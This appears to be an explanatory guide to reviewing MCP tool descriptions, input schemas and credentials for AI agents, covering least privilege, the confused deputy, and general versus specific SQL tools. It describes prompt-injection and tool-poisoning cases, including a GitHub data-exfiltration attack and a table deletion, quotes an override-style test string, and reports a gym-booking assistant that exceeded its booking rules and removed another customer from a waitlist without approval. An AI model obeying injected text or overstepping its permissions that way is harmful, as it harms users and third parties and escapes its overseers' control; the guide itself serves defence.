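# Reviewing and Constraining Tool Descriptions and Argument Schemas for AI Agents

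## How a tool definition shapes what an agent does

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as booking a flight or fixing a software bug. A language model by itself only produces text, so the agent needs tools to act. Tools are functions in other programs that search the web, query a database, send a message or change a file. The model normally sees a *tool definition* instead of the tool's code. The definition contains the tool's name, a prose *description* of what the tool does and when to use it, and an *input schema* that specifies the arguments the tool accepts.

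Tool definitions are worth reviewing because the model acts on them. A vague description can lead the model to choose the wrong tool, and a loose schema lets it send values nobody intended. Some definitions also come from untrusted third parties, who may have written them to mislead.

Most of the recent evidence concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems, describes MCP as the de facto standard and reports that hundreds of servers were available by early 2026. The current MCP specification is dated 28 July 2026. In MCP's vocabulary, the *host* is the application that runs the agent, gives tool definitions to the model and sends out the model's calls. A *tool server* is the program that publishes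 the definitions and carries out the calls. An organisation may pick its tools from a *tool registry*, which is either a public catalogue or its own.

### The path of a single call

The specification's standard example is a harmless tool that looks up the weather. When the host connects to the weather server, it sends a request named `tools/list`, and the server answers with the definitions of its tools. Without its display title and icon, the entry in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* amounts to this:

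```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get current weather information for a location",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "required": ["location"],
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "City name or zip code"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The tool has one *argument field*, `location`, whose value the model writes. The field has its own short description, separate from the tool's. A definition can include a few other parts, which are meant for different readers.

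| Part of the definition | In `get_weather` | Who or what uses it |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | `get_weather` | The model, to select the tool; the host, to find the right server |
| `title`, `icons` | A display name and a picture | People, in the host's interface |
| `description` | One sentence | The model, as text |
| `inputSchema` | One field, `location` | The model, as text; checking code, if the host or the server runs any |
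| `outputSchema` (optional) | Absent | Code that checks the tool's result |
| `annotations` (optional) | Absent | The host, as hints about the tool's behaviour |

Hosts must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The draft text on the Model Context Protocol site also marks a tool's description as optional, so a reviewer may encounter a tool without one.

A host usually connects to several servers. According to the *Architecture overview* of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), it fetches the tool definitions from each server and merges them into one list for the model. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so two servers may both offer a tool named `search`, and the specification advises hosts to add a prefix to tell them apart. Shen and colleagues write that MCP requires the host to present every available tool to the model. According to the *Architecture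 overview*, however, MCP does not dictate how an application manages what its model reads, and a host with many servers can load definitions as they become relevant. A reviewer therefore has to find out which definitions a particular host gives the model, and when.

According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the interface for the company's Claude models builds a system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the conversation, and inserts the tool definitions there in JSON Schema form. The model therefore receives the whole schema as text, including the descriptions of individual fields. In April 2026, the software developer Simon Willison asked Claude for an exact copy of its tool descriptions and parameters and got a list of them. A model can make mistakes in such a list, but Claude could hardly have produced one without the definitions in its prompt.

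Suppose the user now asks about the weather in New York. The model selects the tool and writes a small piece of JSON:

```json
{ "name": "get_weather", "arguments": { "location": "New York" } }
```

Nothing has happened outside the conversation yet. The host picks out the call, looks up which server offers `get_weather`, and sends that server the tool's name and arguments. The server runs its own code and returns a line of text, which in the specification's example gives the weather as 72°F and partly cloudy. The host adds that text to the conversation, and the model reads it before writing an answer.

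The server receives little besides the arguments. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should not be able to read it. This protects the user's privacy but limits what the server can check. The weather server can check that `location` is a string, but not whether the user asked about New York or the model took the name from a web page.

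Whether code enforces the schema depends on the host and the server. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool whose `passengers` field should contain a whole number. By default, Claude might write "two", or the digit 2 in quotation marks, and either could break the booking function. If the developer turns on strict mode, Anthropic's software restricts the model, as it writes, to output that fits the schema. The MCP specification also requires servers to validate all inputs, but a given server may not comply.

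An *advisory constraint* is a written limit that the model may or may not follow, while an *enforced constraint* is one that code checks, so that a call which breaks it does not run. In `get_weather`, the description "City name or zip code" is advisory. The requirement that `location` be a string is also advisory until a program checks it, even though it is written in a formal language.

### What the input schema permits

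JSON Schema is a standard vocabulary for describing data in JSON, the text format that MCP messages use. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) makes JSON Schema 2020-12 the default version and requires every schema to be valid under the version it declares. Reviewers can follow most tool definitions if they know four JSON Schema concepts.

The keyword `type` sets the kind of value a field accepts: a string of text, a whole number, a true-or-false value, a list, or an object, which is a set of named fields. The arguments of a tool call always form an object. Here, the `location` field has the type string, and because the schema doesn't restrict it further, it accepts any text. A field like this is called a *free-text field*.

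The `required` keyword lists the fields that a call must contain. JSON Schema's reference page *object* explains that fields are optional by default, so a schema that declares five fields and requires none accepts an empty object. The keyword only checks that a field is present, so a required string can still be empty unless the schema sets a minimum length.

A schema can use `enum` to limit a value to a fixed list, called an *enumeration*. JSON Schema's *Enumerated values* gives the example of a traffic light, where the list contains red, amber and green, and a call with blue fails.

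The fourth idea is that an object accepts fields the schema does not mention, unless the schema sets `additionalProperties` to false. Such a field is called an *undeclared field*. This surprises many people, since a schema's author may well assume that the listed fields are the only ones allowed.

Anthropic's documentation has its own version of `get_weather`, with a second, optional field named `unit` that takes either celsius or fahrenheit. With that field added to the MCP example, a validator would give these verdicts:

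| Arguments | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `{"location": "New York"}` | Valid | `unit` is optional |
| `{}` | Invalid | `location` is missing |
| `{"location": 10001}` | Invalid | A number, where the schema requires a string |
| `{"location": "New York", "unit": "kelvin"}` | Invalid | Kelvin is not in the enumeration |
| `{"location": "New York", "days": 7}` | Valid | Nothing forbids the undeclared field `days` |
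| `{"location": "Ignore the forecast and list all users"}` | Valid | Any string will do |

The call with 10001 reasonably follows the field's description, which invites a zip code, but it still fails. The last two calls pass, although nobody designing a weather tool had them in mind. A server that reads only `location` will ignore the undeclared `days` field, but one that passes the whole object to another program will pass `days` along too. For tools that take no arguments, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends setting `additionalProperties` to false and notes that a bare `{"type": "object"}` accepts any object.

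### Choosing a tool and filling in its fields

A tool definition influences two separate decisions: which tool the model calls, if any, and then what it writes in that tool's fields.

The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own, based on its understanding of the context and the user's request. The specification adds that there should always be a person who can refuse a call. The model's prompt includes each tool's name, description and schema along with the user's own words, so Shen and colleagues overstate the point when they say that the model decides whether to call a tool solely on the basis of its description field. Elsewhere in their catalogue, they list name, description and schema together. Still, the description is the part with room to explain when a tool applies, and Anthropic calls detailed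 descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools perform. Anthropic gives its customers this advice without measurements, but it also trains the model they use.

A host can also make this first decision for the model. Anthropic's interface has one setting that forces the model to call a named tool and another that prevents it from calling any. Several of Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return an error if a developer uses the first setting. With those models, developers must leave the choice open or remove the tools that the model should not pick.

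The second decision depends heavily on the short descriptions inside the schema. Three weather tools in the MCP and Anthropic documentation each have a required string field named `location`, but the descriptions of that field differ. The first calls for a city name or zip code, the second for a city and state, and the third for a city name, an address or a pair of coordinates. A validator would treat the three fields identically, but a model would not. The third description could lead it to send someone's home address to an outside weather service when the name of the town would have been enough.

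Strict mode guarantees that the tool's name is on the list and that the arguments fit the schema, but not that the tool is the right one or that New York is the city the user meant. If the model keeps picking the wrong tool, the reviewer should first check the descriptions of tools with overlapping uses, and if it picks the right tool but sends a bad value, the reviewer should check how that field is defined.

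### How an unintended action arises

A model can make mistakes even when nobody is trying to mislead it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant in a gym-booking system. While trying to get a user a place in a class, the assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym's rules permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. Whatever its tool definitions were, the system let an assistant acting for one customer change another customer's entry. The passenger count written as "two" is a smaller error and much easier to catch, because a validator can detect it. The change to the waiting list may have been well formed, in which case a validator that checked only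 the format would have accepted it.

*Prompt injection* is text in a web page, email, file, earlier tool result or other material that the model reads and takes as an instruction. All of this material arrives as text in the same conversation as the user's request. Shen and colleagues recount an attack from early 2025 that used malicious files placed in public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A developer's assistant opened one of these files with its repository-reading tool. The text in the file led the assistant to use a second tool to send out sensitive data from the developer's private repositories. Shen and colleagues describe such attacks as chains of individually benign tools. Accurate tool descriptions would not have prevented the attack, because the assistant used the tools for what they do.

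The publisher of a tool can also be the attacker. A tool's definition goes into the prompt alongside the host's own instructions, so a publisher can write one that misleads the model, which is known as *tool poisoning*. Shen and colleagues cite community reports of poisoned descriptions in two public registries, Smithery and Glama. These reports show that tool poisoning happens outside the laboratory, but not how common it is. The Model Context Protocol does not verify the name and version that a server reports, and its specification warns against relying on them for security decisions. The list of tools may also change, so a publisher can supply an honest definition for review and a different one later. A malicious server can also attack without using a tool definition, in ways that reviewing definitions would not reveal. For example, a flaw in `mcp-remote`, a widely used connection program,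 let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine by sending a crafted web address during login.

A reviewer needs to know what caused an action because a remedy for one cause may not work for another. Clearer wording reduces the model's own mistakes, but it does little against an injected instruction, which competes with the wording, and nothing against a hostile publisher, who writes the wording. An enforced constraint restricts the value regardless of why the model chose it. A field that accepts only celsius and fahrenheit rejects everything else, whether the model was careless or somebody had misled it. But the publisher also writes the schema, so the limits on a hostile publisher have to come from the host or from the permissions that the organisation grants.

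### Least privilege and the confused deputy

How much harm a bad call can do depends on the tool's *reach*, meaning the operations it can perform and the objects it can access with its credentials. Two ideas much older than AI agents are useful for analyzing reach.

Least privilege is the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. The classic source is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a modern restatement of their list, applies the rule to every program and every user. For example, an agent that answers customers' questions about their orders by querying a database needs only a login that can read the orders table. If the tool server uses an administrator's login instead, the same tool can delete the customer records, and whether it does depends only on what the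 model writes in the query field. MCP also lets a server apply the rule when it lists its tools, by returning only those that the caller's permissions cover.

Government agencies now apply the same thinking to agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists privilege first among its five classes of risk. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with five counterparts from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. TechInformed reported that the agencies warn that an agent with too many privileges can amplify a single compromise, and that they describe a "confused deputy" scenario.

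A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives an example, which he calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could give Tymshare's compiler the name of a file for debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, and staff had given it permission to write files in its home directory so that it could save them. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write there, even though the customer did not.

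Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler holding authority from two sources, the customer and the company, with no way to keep them apart. An agent is in much the same position. In the GitHub attack, the instruction came from a stranger's file and the access to private repositories came from the developer, and the assistant combined the two. Hardy also observes that the code for writing debugging output was originally correct and became wrong only when the staff added the new permission. Similarly, a tool definition may pass review and become dangerous later, with no change to its text, because someone has given the server a broader credential.

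Least privilege would have partly helped at Tymshare. If the compiler had held permission to write only to the statistics file, the bills would have survived. But a customer could still have named the statistics file, which Hardy notes also needed protection. His remedy was to have the customer pass a *capability* instead of a bare file name. A capability is a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would use the customer's token to write the customer's output and its own token to write the statistics.

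Arguments in MCP are closer to the file names. A shopping server, for example, may give the model a basket number to use in later calls. For servers that authenticate their callers, the specification describes this number as "a name, not a capability" and says the server should check the caller's right to that basket on every call. The same caution applies to any field in which the model writes the name of a file, an account or a customer. The schema can check whether the name is well formed, but the server still has to work out whose authority it is acting on.

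## Comparing what a tool can do with what its job needs

The reviewer first lists the operations and objects that the tool's credentials give it access to, then lists the ones its job requires, and records any access the job does not require. A mistaken or manipulated call can use this extra access, which a correct call never uses. This comparison comes before any work on descriptions and schemas, because rewriting them does not change what the credentials allow.

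### Reviewing `execute_sql`

SQL is the language that programs use to query and change most databases. Many tool servers offer a single tool, often named `execute_sql`, that runs whatever SQL the model writes. The MCP specification has one among its own examples. In Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, which covers how hosts and servers exchange messages over a network, the definition has these parts:

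| Part of the definition | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | `execute_sql` |
| Description | One phrase: the tool runs SQL on Google Cloud Spanner |
| Field `region` | A required string that states where the query should run |
| Field `query` | A required string that contains the SQL itself |

Spanner is a Google database service. Both fields accept free text, but `query` contains the whole instruction to the database. In the specification's sample call, it is `SELECT * FROM users`, which returns every column of every row in the `users` table. The schema would also accept `DROP TABLE users`, which deletes the table, because it allows any string in `query`.

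A reviewer can learn very little from a tool's definition about what the tool can do, and tools with similar names can have different powers. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, the `execute_sql` tool on Google's hosted Spanner server can read and change data, but changing the database's structure requires another tool, `update_database_schema`. Google also publishes software for organisations that run their own tool servers. That software includes the tool described in Google's *spanner-execute-sql*, which takes one string and runs it, and its read-only setting is off by default.

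To find the reach, the reviewer has to look up the account that the server logs in with and read the permissions that the account holds in the database. Suppose a shop runs an agent that tells customers where their orders are, and its `execute_sql` tool logs in with the account that the shop's developers use for maintenance. The comparison might look like this:

| | What the account can reach | What the job needs | Difference |
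|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Reading, adding, changing and deleting rows; altering and deleting tables | Reading rows | Every change to data or tables |
| Tables | All tables in the database | Orders and deliveries | Payments, staff records and everything else |
| Rows | Every customer's | Those of the customer who is asking | Other customers' orders |
| Size of result | No limit | A few rows | Bulk copying, and slow queries that hold up other users |

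A separate account that can only read the orders and deliveries tables would remove the differences in operations and tables. Ordinary table permissions do not separate one customer's rows from another's, but some databases offer row-level security, which limits the rows that a given user can see. The shop could also replace the tool with a narrower one that only looks up the current customer's orders. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* advises against making the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. Here the application's code would supply the customer's number, and the tool would have no field for it. If any difference remains, the reviewer should write down why the organisation accepts it.

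The reviewer should also check which other tools use the same account. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAP* that a tool server typically logs in to its database once and sends every later query under that login. If a reporting tool and a maintenance tool share an account, the database applies the same permissions to both, so the reporting tool can do anything the maintenance tool can.

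### Excess privilege in public servers

Ma and colleagues also measured how common such differences are. They started from 10,862 records of MCP servers in two public collections and identified 272 code repositories for servers that use an SQL database. They retrieved 254; the other 18 were private or unavailable. For each repository, they compared the privileges requested in the setup instructions and configuration with the operations in the code. They classified both as read-only, write (changing data) or admin (changing tables or roles, or unrestricted access). They counted a repository as over-provisioned if the requested privileges were in a higher class than the operations in its code.

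By this measure, 207 of the 254 repositories (81.5%) were over-provisioned. In 47 of them, the setup material explicitly calls for root, superuser or all privileges, and in 31 of those the code only reads and adds rows. The instructions for one server recommend a database superuser, although the server reads just three tables of metadata. The code in 46 repositories (18.1%) also contained real passwords or other database credentials.

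These figures describe what developers tell their users to do, and a careful administrator may ignore the advice. The comparison also leaves out queries that exist only at run time. If a server's only tool is `execute_sql`, the model writes the queries and the code may contain little SQL of its own, so the server could appear to need less access than its users do. On the other hand, the study misses the kind of excess that the shop has in its tables and rows, because the three classes don't distinguish an account that can read every table from one that can read a single table.

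To show what excess privilege permits, Ma and colleagues set up an analytics server that was meant to read data but had administrator credentials. An ordinary reporting query worked as expected. Hostile text in the context then led the workflow to choose an administrative operation, which deleted a table of user identifiers, names and email addresses. The audit log recorded an administrative operation by an authenticated account, so nothing in the log would have looked like a break-in. This single constructed case shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would.

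*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, an earlier survey, covers more kinds of server but measures only what they can do, not what their jobs need. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) automatically searched the source code of 2,562 applications from MCP Market, a directory of tool servers, for calls to sensitive functions.

| Resource | Examples of what the code does | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
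| Network | Opens a connection, looks up an address | 1,438 | 56% |
| System | Starts another program, runs a shell command | 1,237 | 48% |
| Files | Opens, reads or writes a file | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | Allocates memory directly, loads a low-level library | 25 | 1% |

A sensitive call is not necessarily excessive, although Li and colleagues label these calls as threats. A weather tool, for example, has to use the network. The survey is more useful for showing what a reviewer will encounter. About half of the applications contain code that works with other programs or system settings, and in each case the reviewer should ask which part of the job requires it. One of the paper's case studies is a blog-publishing plugin that runs other programs and copies files without restriction. The plugin may well need to copy files to publish a post, but it probably doesn't need to copy them from anywhere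 on the machine.

The survey's rankings deserve less weight. Li and colleagues report that developer tools make the most sensitive calls, 626, and that GitHub projects with few stars account for 1,837. The category totals add up to 2,617, which is close to the number of applications in the survey, so they probably count applications, not calls. If so, developer tools rank first mainly because the directory lists so many of them.

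A server can also offer more than a job needs even when each of its tools is narrow. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, reported that GitHub's official server offered over 90 tools, whose definitions took up more than 46,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process). These counts may have changed since. The server had a tool for reading proposed code changes, but also tools for deleting files and the logs of automated workflows. An assistant that summarises proposed changes needs only a few of the reading tools, but anyone who gets a hostile instruction into the text it reads could try to make it use the others too.

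Errico and colleagues propose an allowlist of tools for each role, so that an analyst's agent gets tools that read and an engineer's agent also gets tools that write. They found that most hosts at the time gave users no easy way to set this up. An allowlist limits which tools the model can call, but the server still holds the same GitHub credential. A reviewer should also ask for a narrower credential, since a flaw in a permitted tool could otherwise let an attacker use the permissions the allowlist was meant to block.

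### Finding capabilities with a scanner

Reading every server's code by hand takes a long time. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a program that automates part of this review.

The program's static analysis searches the server's Python code and tool definitions for keywords and patterns from a rulebook, without running the code. For example, it treats `subprocess.run`, a Python function that starts another program, as evidence that the server can execute commands, and code that opens a file in write mode as evidence that it can write files. The program then adds up a weighted risk score and suggests precautions, such as giving the server read-only access to the directories it needs.

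Its dynamic analysis runs the server in an isolated container. A test program calls the server's tools with attack strings as arguments, such as shell commands and file paths that lead out of the permitted directory. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records the resulting system calls, file accesses and network connections.

Huang and colleagues tried static and dynamic analysis on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Static analysis detected both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it does not yet support JavaScript. Dynamic analysis detected all nine. Before relying on a clean static report, a reviewer should check that the scanner supports the server's language.

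The perfect result for dynamic analysis is weaker evidence than it looks. Every server in the set was vulnerable, so the test could not measure how often the program flags harmless ones. Five of the JavaScript servers also received the same risk score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a deceptive name. The score may partly reflect what any JavaScript server does when it runs. Dynamic analysis is also harder to set up, since it needs a Linux machine and containers with special privileges.

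In a larger test, static analysis found at least one of its risk indicators in 367 (74.7%) of 491 samples from MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool definitions. A keyword search depends on the attacker using the expected words, and the other 124 samples contained no explicit indicator.

A scanner can find only part of what a tool can do. It may detect that a server connects to a database, but the damage the server can do there depends on the account someone configures later. The scanner also has no information about the job, so a person who knows what the agent is for has to list what the tool needs.

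### One general tool or several specific ones

For a tool like `execute_sql`, the organisation usually has to decide whether to keep the general tool and restrict what its account can do, or replace it with several specific tools that each run a query someone has already written and reviewed. Errico and colleagues prefer specific tools, partly for accuracy, because a model that writes a new query each time may answer the same question differently on different days. They criticise the official server of Snowflake, a data-warehouse software company, for accepting arbitrary SQL, and suggest tools such as `get_revenue_for_month`, whose only fields are a month and a year.

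Bogliolo (2026), in *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection*, tested the accuracy argument in August 2026. The benchmark uses Sakila, a sample database for a film-rental business, and gives models access to it through three different servers:

- The raw SQL server has one `execute_sql` tool. The model's prompt describes the structure of the six tables that the tasks involve.
- The domain server has five tools for things that the shop's staff do, such as summarising a customer's account or checking how many copies of a film are available. The tools accept names and titles, and the SQL behind them contains the shop's rules.
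- The thin server has four tools that mostly correspond to tables, with minimal descriptions. Bogliolo intended it to resemble a developer's first attempt.

Four models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, ran on local hardware. Each model attempted 17 tasks three times on each server. One task was to find a customer by surname. A harder one was to recommend two popular science-fiction films that a named customer had not rented before. Of 612 planned runs, 609 finished. A program scored each run from 0 to 1 by comparing its answers with correct ones computed from the database.

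| Server | Mean score | Fully correct runs | Runs scoring zero | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain tools | 0.939 | 174 of 204 (85%) | 3 | 3,582 |
| Raw SQL | 0.666 | 67 of 201 (33%) | 7 | 11,858 |
| Thin tools | 0.605 | 63 of 204 (31%) | 19 | 9,372 |

All four models did better with domain tools than with raw SQL. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 gained the most, rising from 0.583 to 0.929, and no model scored below 0.90 with the domain tools. Bogliolo concludes that a good set of tools lets an organisation use a smaller, cheaper model for routine requests.

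Much of the difference came from rules that a model cannot look up in a table. For example, a rental is overdue if the customer still has the film and the rental period has ended. Models that wrote their own SQL often checked only whether the customer still had the film. With the domain tools, the prepared query checked both conditions and the model reported the result. Raw SQL did as well as the domain tools on some simple tasks, such as reporting that no customer had the surname Doe.

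The thin tools scored lower than raw SQL with three of the four models. Bogliolo attributes this to the tools leaving all the reasoning to the model while removing its freedom to write a query that would answer the question directly. Splitting a general tool into smaller ones therefore does not by itself make an agent more accurate. It can still limit what the agent can reach, because each thin tool runs a fixed query, and an organisation might accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for that limit.

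The size of the gap in favour of domain tools is less certain than its direction. Bogliolo also wrote the framework that runs the tools, and developed both the tools and the scoring against the same 17 tasks, with no separate tasks for a final test. The scores are not strictly comparable either, because the scoring program checked how models used the domain and thin tools but judged raw SQL only on the final answer. The three repetitions add little evidence, because the models ran with settings that make their output as repeatable as possible. Raw SQL was probably helped by a database description that fitted easily into the prompt, as a large company's would not.

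The benchmark does not include the most capable models available, and Bogliolo accepts that these may close part of the gap. It also measures accuracy, not resistance to attack, since none of its 17 tasks contains a hostile instruction. Bogliolo argues that without a field for arbitrary SQL, an injected instruction can change which tool the model calls but cannot rewrite the query. This follows from the design, as long as the server passes the model's values to the database as data and never as part of the SQL. But the account-summary tool finds customers by name, so an injected instruction could still make the model look up another customer's account.

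### The case for general tools

Specific tools can only answer questions that somebody foresaw. Bogliolo expects a curated set to cover the large majority of requests (the paper's "95/5 heuristic") but does not measure the share. For anything else, an engineer writes and reviews a new tool. That works for a request that will come up again, but it is slow for an analyst exploring data, whose next question depends on the last answer.

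OpenAI chose a general design for the data agent its own employees use. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that writes and runs SQL on a platform with 70,000 datasets and more than 3,500 internal users. At this scale, nobody could prepare a tool for every question. If a query returns no rows because of a faulty join or filter, the agent looks for the mistake and tries again. The team tests the agent by comparing its queries and their results with handwritten reference queries and their results.

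OpenAI's agent can query only the tables that the employee using it already has permission to access, so it cannot give one employee another's access. However, an employee's access is usually much wider than a single question requires. An analyst who can read several hundred tables may ask about one of them, and a hidden instruction could direct the agent to query the others. Such an instruction could arrive through internal messages, documents or web search results, all of which the agent can read. Xu and colleagues explain the access controls and the links that let users inspect each query's results, but they do not describe a test against prompt injection.

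Many narrow tools also take up space in the prompt. Tool definitions and results can take up more than 50,000 tokens before an agent reads a request, according to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*. OpenAI charges for definitions as part of the input and suggests aiming for fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn. Sam Partee of Arcade, a company that builds tools for agents, gave the same number in a 2026 talk. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's summary of the talk, *The Tool Abstraction Problem*, models choose less well among more than about 20 tools, and an agent with over 40 should probably be split into two. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has about 20 tools, and its team is reluctant to add more because each one gives the model another option to consider, according to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026).

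The agreement on 20 is weaker than it looks. OpenAI calls its figure a soft suggestion and advises developers to test different numbers, and Arcade has a commercial interest in how companies design tools. The objection has also weakened, because OpenAI's newer models can search for a tool and load its definition only when they need it. A set of specific tools doesn't have to be large, either. Bogliolo's domain server had five, and Partee recommends building one tool around a whole task instead of several that each copy one function of an existing program. The team that built OpenAI's data agent also restricted and merged some of its tools, because overlapping tools confused the agent.

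A more recent argument is that agents work best with a tool that runs code. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) advises developers to rely on tools that Claude already uses well, such as bash, a program that runs typed commands. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software bugs, solving 49% of the problems with only bash and a text editor. Running code also lets a model filter a large result before reading it. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, that ability raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 from 45.3% to 61.6%. Newer models have since replaced both of these models, and Anthropic advises developers to keep re-examining which actions need their own tool.

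Even so, the same guidance suggests dedicated tools for actions that require a security boundary. A bash call reaches the host as a string of text, whether the command lists a folder or deletes it. A call to a dedicated tool has named fields with set types, so the host can check it, show it to the user, block it or record it. Anthropic proposes reversibility as a test for which actions need a dedicated tool, and the host can ask the user to confirm those that are hard to undo. In Claude Code, a second Claude model can instead check whether each command is safe, but Anthropic recommends this only for tasks where users trust the general direction of the work.

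An organisation can use both kinds of tool together, so that the model sorts and combines data with code while a specific tool still controls a payment or a deletion. OpenAI's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a system in which the model writes a program that calls other tools. Developers decide for each tool whether the model may call it directly, from a program, or both ways. If an MCP tool requires approval, the program pauses until somebody approves the call.

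The comparison between what a tool can do and what its job needs applies to code execution as well as SQL. Code in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) with no credentials and no network access can damage little beyond the files in it. If the sandbox contains the password to a production database, the code can do whatever that password permits, and narrowly scoped tools offer no protection because the code can bypass them. The reviewer should list the files, network addresses and credentials available inside the sandbox and compare them with what the task needs.

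### When each choice is reasonable

A general query tool is reasonable if people are exploring data, know enough to recognise a wrong answer, and use an account that can read only data they are already allowed to see. Bogliolo accepts generic SQL on similar terms, when the users are expert analysts and the consequences are small. Google is stricter about its own `spanner-execute-sql`. It intends the tool for developers' assistants with a person in the loop and warns against using it for production agents. General code execution suits programming and data analysis for the same reason SQL suits analysts, if the sandbox holds only what the task requires.

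Specific tools are better when the same requests recur, when the users cannot check the SQL, or when the agent acts without a person reviewing each step. They also suit small models, the only kind for which Bogliolo's benchmark provides evidence. An action that is hard to reverse should have its own tool even if the agent has a general one for everything else, and the general tool's credentials should not permit that action. Otherwise the model can take that action through the general tool and bypass the check on the dedicated one.

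A read-only general tool is a compromise. Besides `execute_sql`, Google Cloud offers `execute_sql_readonly`, which runs queries but cannot change data. The model can still read anything the account can, so it could still leak data.

Bogliolo also suggests offering general and specific tools to different audiences under different credentials. In the shop, the customers' agent would get an order-status tool with no field for the customer's number, and its account could read only orders and deliveries. Analysts would get a read-only query tool under their own logins. The developers would keep the maintenance account, and no agent that talks to customers would use it.

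## Writing descriptions that lead to the right tool

Once a tool's scope fits its purpose, the reviewer can check the description the model uses to decide when to call it. An honest author can write a misleading description, often by writing for programmers. Programmers can read the code or ask a colleague when a sentence is unclear, but the model has only the tool definition. Descriptions written to manipulate the model's choice need separate checks.

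### How a model chooses between tools

*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats tool choice as probabilistic, with the model calling the tool whose definition it scores as most likely to fit the request. The model may call no tool if the right tool's description is too vague, and it calls the wrong tool if that tool's description fits the request better.

Suppose a shop customer asks where a parcel is. The tool description "Returns the delivery status of the customer's open orders" closely matches the question. "Handles orders" also matches, but it matches a refund request just as well.

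Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested which parts of a tool's definition affect whether a model chooses it. They gave five models requests that several tools could handle, and varied one part of the definition at a time. With three tools to choose from, explaining the parameters or the result in the description clearly raised a tool's chances of being chosen in 21 of 30 comparisons and clearly lowered them in none. Changing the argument fields had an even larger effect. When an email tool's `to` field was renamed `recipient_id`, the models chose that tool for only 1% to 10% of requests, compared with 50% for an even split. The new name probably suggested an account number instead of an email address. The drop disappeared when both versions of the field had the same description.

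When the tools differed only in name, most of the models usually chose the first one listed. So if two descriptions give a model no reason to prefer either tool, its choice may depend on the order of the list, which neither tool's author controls.

Better wording will not fix every wrong tool choice. *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) measured attention, the weight a model gives each part of its input, in failures on a standard test of tool use. In 80% of the failures, the correct tool's definition received more attention than any other, and the model still called something else. Moving that definition in the list or repeating it repaired at most 23% of the failures. The study used fairly small models (3 to 32 billion parameters) and did not test rewritten descriptions.

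### Common defects

The simplest defect is an unclear purpose. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a tool whose whole description is "Process some data." Its code only puts a number and a name into a fixed sentence. A model could choose this tool for almost any request about data and would get nothing useful back. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li et al., 2026) gives an example from PayPal's official server, which describes its `create_invoice` tool only as "Creates PayPal Invoice Link". A model cannot tell from this whether the tool also sends the invoice to the customer.

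A description that exaggerates what a tool does can draw calls away from better tools. In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) planted flawed copies of real tools, some with exaggerated descriptions, among the tools available to eight models. Asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 passed over `convert_units` and called `advanced_convert_units`, a copy described as having "research-grade" power. On average, the six commercial models called an exaggerated copy in 21.6% of the tasks that included one. For every other kind of flaw, the average was 10% or less. Models varied widely, and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never called a planted tool. Adding "advanced" or "comprehensive" to a description just to sound professional could cause the same mistake.

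Two accurate descriptions can also mislead a model if the tools overlap. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025), a test of multi-step tool use, reports that models confuse tools that share some abilities but differ in scope, inputs or limits. The shop's agent might have `get_order_status` for open orders and `search_orders` for past ones, and "Finds order information" would be true of both. Neither description looks faulty alone, so the reviewer should read them side by side. If no short sentence can distinguish two tools, merging them may be better.

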